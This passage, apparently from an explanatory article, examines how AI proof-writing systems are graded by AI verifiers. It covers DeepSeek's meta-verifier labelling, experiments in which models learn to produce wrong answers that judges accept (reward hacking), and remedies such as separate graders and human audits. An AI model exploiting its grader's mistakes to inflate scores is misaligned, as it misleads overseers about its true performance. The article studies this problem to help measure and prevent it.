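As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training examples. For each new proof, the team ran many verifier analyses and used the meta-verifier to check the faults they reported. A proof got a low mark if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave that mark, and a 1 if it confirmed no faults. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced all human marks. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks. But if every analysis misses an error, this procedure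 labels the proof correct and trains the verifier to accept the same error.

For the hardest problems, the final model starts with 64 proofs and writes 64 analyses of each. It then revises the best proofs using the criticisms, for up to 16 rounds, and stops early if a proof passes all 64 analyses. Even a correct proof may fail this test. If each analysis had an independent 1% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the proof would pass all 64 only 53% of the time. As with voting, the test is much less likely to catch an error that the model can't recognise.

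Human experts marked the contest proofs this search produced. They gave full marks on five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO, 73.8% on the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam. Experts also marked the model's proofs for IMO-ProofBench. The experts worked with DeepSeek and were not the contests' official graders, but their scores don't depend on the verifier's ratings of the proofs it selected.

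DeepSeek's verifier marked the proofs in two other results. One compared DeepSeek's model with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems, and the other tested repeated revision on problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist. Of the three models compared, only DeepSeek's had been trained to score well with that verifier, which could account for part of its lead on the in-house problems.

### Learning what a grader accepts

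The clearest experiment on this effect used school arithmetic problems, not proofs. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small Qwen model to prefer answers that it had judged correct without seeing the right answer. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of right answers stayed near 20%. The pass rate did not inflate when the reward came from checking answers against the correct ones, which supports the view that the judge's mistakes caused the inflation.

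The wrong answers also became more convincing to other models. A Gemma judge accepted 92% of wrong answers, up from 76%, and a Llama judge accepted 57%, up from 48%. Choosing from 16 computer programs had a similar effect, even without training. The judge was much more likely to approve the chosen programs, but the share that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

Zhou had restricted the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low, which left many wrong answers for the judge to accept. With normal reasoning, the gap between the pass rate and the true score was about 9 to 13 percentage points. In a repeat with a Gemma model, the pass rate was inflated in three of five runs. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before assessing the model's, it accepted only about 1% of wrong answers. This remedy is hard to apply to proofs, because two correct proofs can look completely different.

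Studies in other fields suggest that a stronger grader reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, in medicine and science, models still exploited GPT-OSS-120B's mistakes, though less than those of the weaker GPT-4o-mini. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that a grader's mistake matters only if the model can find an answer that triggers it. The survey describes an experiment in which training collapsed in five of ten runs, and 88% of the wrongly accepted answers were empty.

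None of this shows that proof-writing models have learned to fool their graders to the same extent. People who checked some of QED-Nano's proofs found no clear sign that the model had done so, although the automatic grader's scores were sometimes slightly too high. A high score from the training grader alone could reflect better proofs or better exploitation of the grader.

### Separate graders, audits and published proofs

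A developer can use one grader for selection or training and another for the reported score. In the example with 16 drafts, suppose the second grader has the same error rates as the first but its errors are independent. It would pass 90% of the correct submissions and 10% of the wrong ones, and the reported score would match the true score of 48%. If it instead passed 60% of the wrong proofs that the first grader had passed, the reported score would be 72%.

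Using a different model to grade the final proofs therefore doesn't guarantee that its mistakes will be independent of the training grader's. When Zhou trained against three judges together, a fourth judge not used in training went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to 85%. The QED-Nano team used different models to grade proofs during training and for the reported scores, but the model that gave the reported scores had also written the marking schemes used in training.

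Human audits estimate the true score more directly. People check a random sample of the accepted proofs, then multiply the share that are correct by the grader's pass rate. If they check 100 accepted proofs from the example and find 50 correct, the true score is probably between 39% and 57%. The audit doesn't show how many correct drafts the grader discarded, but those drafts don't count towards the score of the submitted proofs.

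Audits of proofs accepted by built-in verifiers have produced very different results. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for research problems, reports that its GPT-5.5 verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs and that specialists agreed with all 17 decisions. With only 17 proofs, the Wilson interval allows an error rate of up to 18%. Google DeepMind's Aletheia, which also has a built-in verifier, offered solutions to 212 of 700 open Erdős problems. *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems* reports that mathematicians could reach a verdict on 200 of the solutions. They found 137 wrong and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of those 63 solved the problem as intended. The two verifiers may differ in quality, but Aletheia's task was also harder, because attempts at hundreds of open problems produce few correct proofs among many wrong ones.

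Publishing the proofs lets people outside the company do such checks. Mahdavi and colleagues, for example, added Google's and OpenAI's published proofs from the 2025 IMO to their test set for graders. But outsiders can't tell from a published proof how many drafts the system rejected before finding it. For a benchmark score, developers would also need to publish the number of drafts, the selection rule and the failed submissions. With the rejected drafts and their marks, outsiders could also measure how often the grader chose a wrong proof over a correct one.
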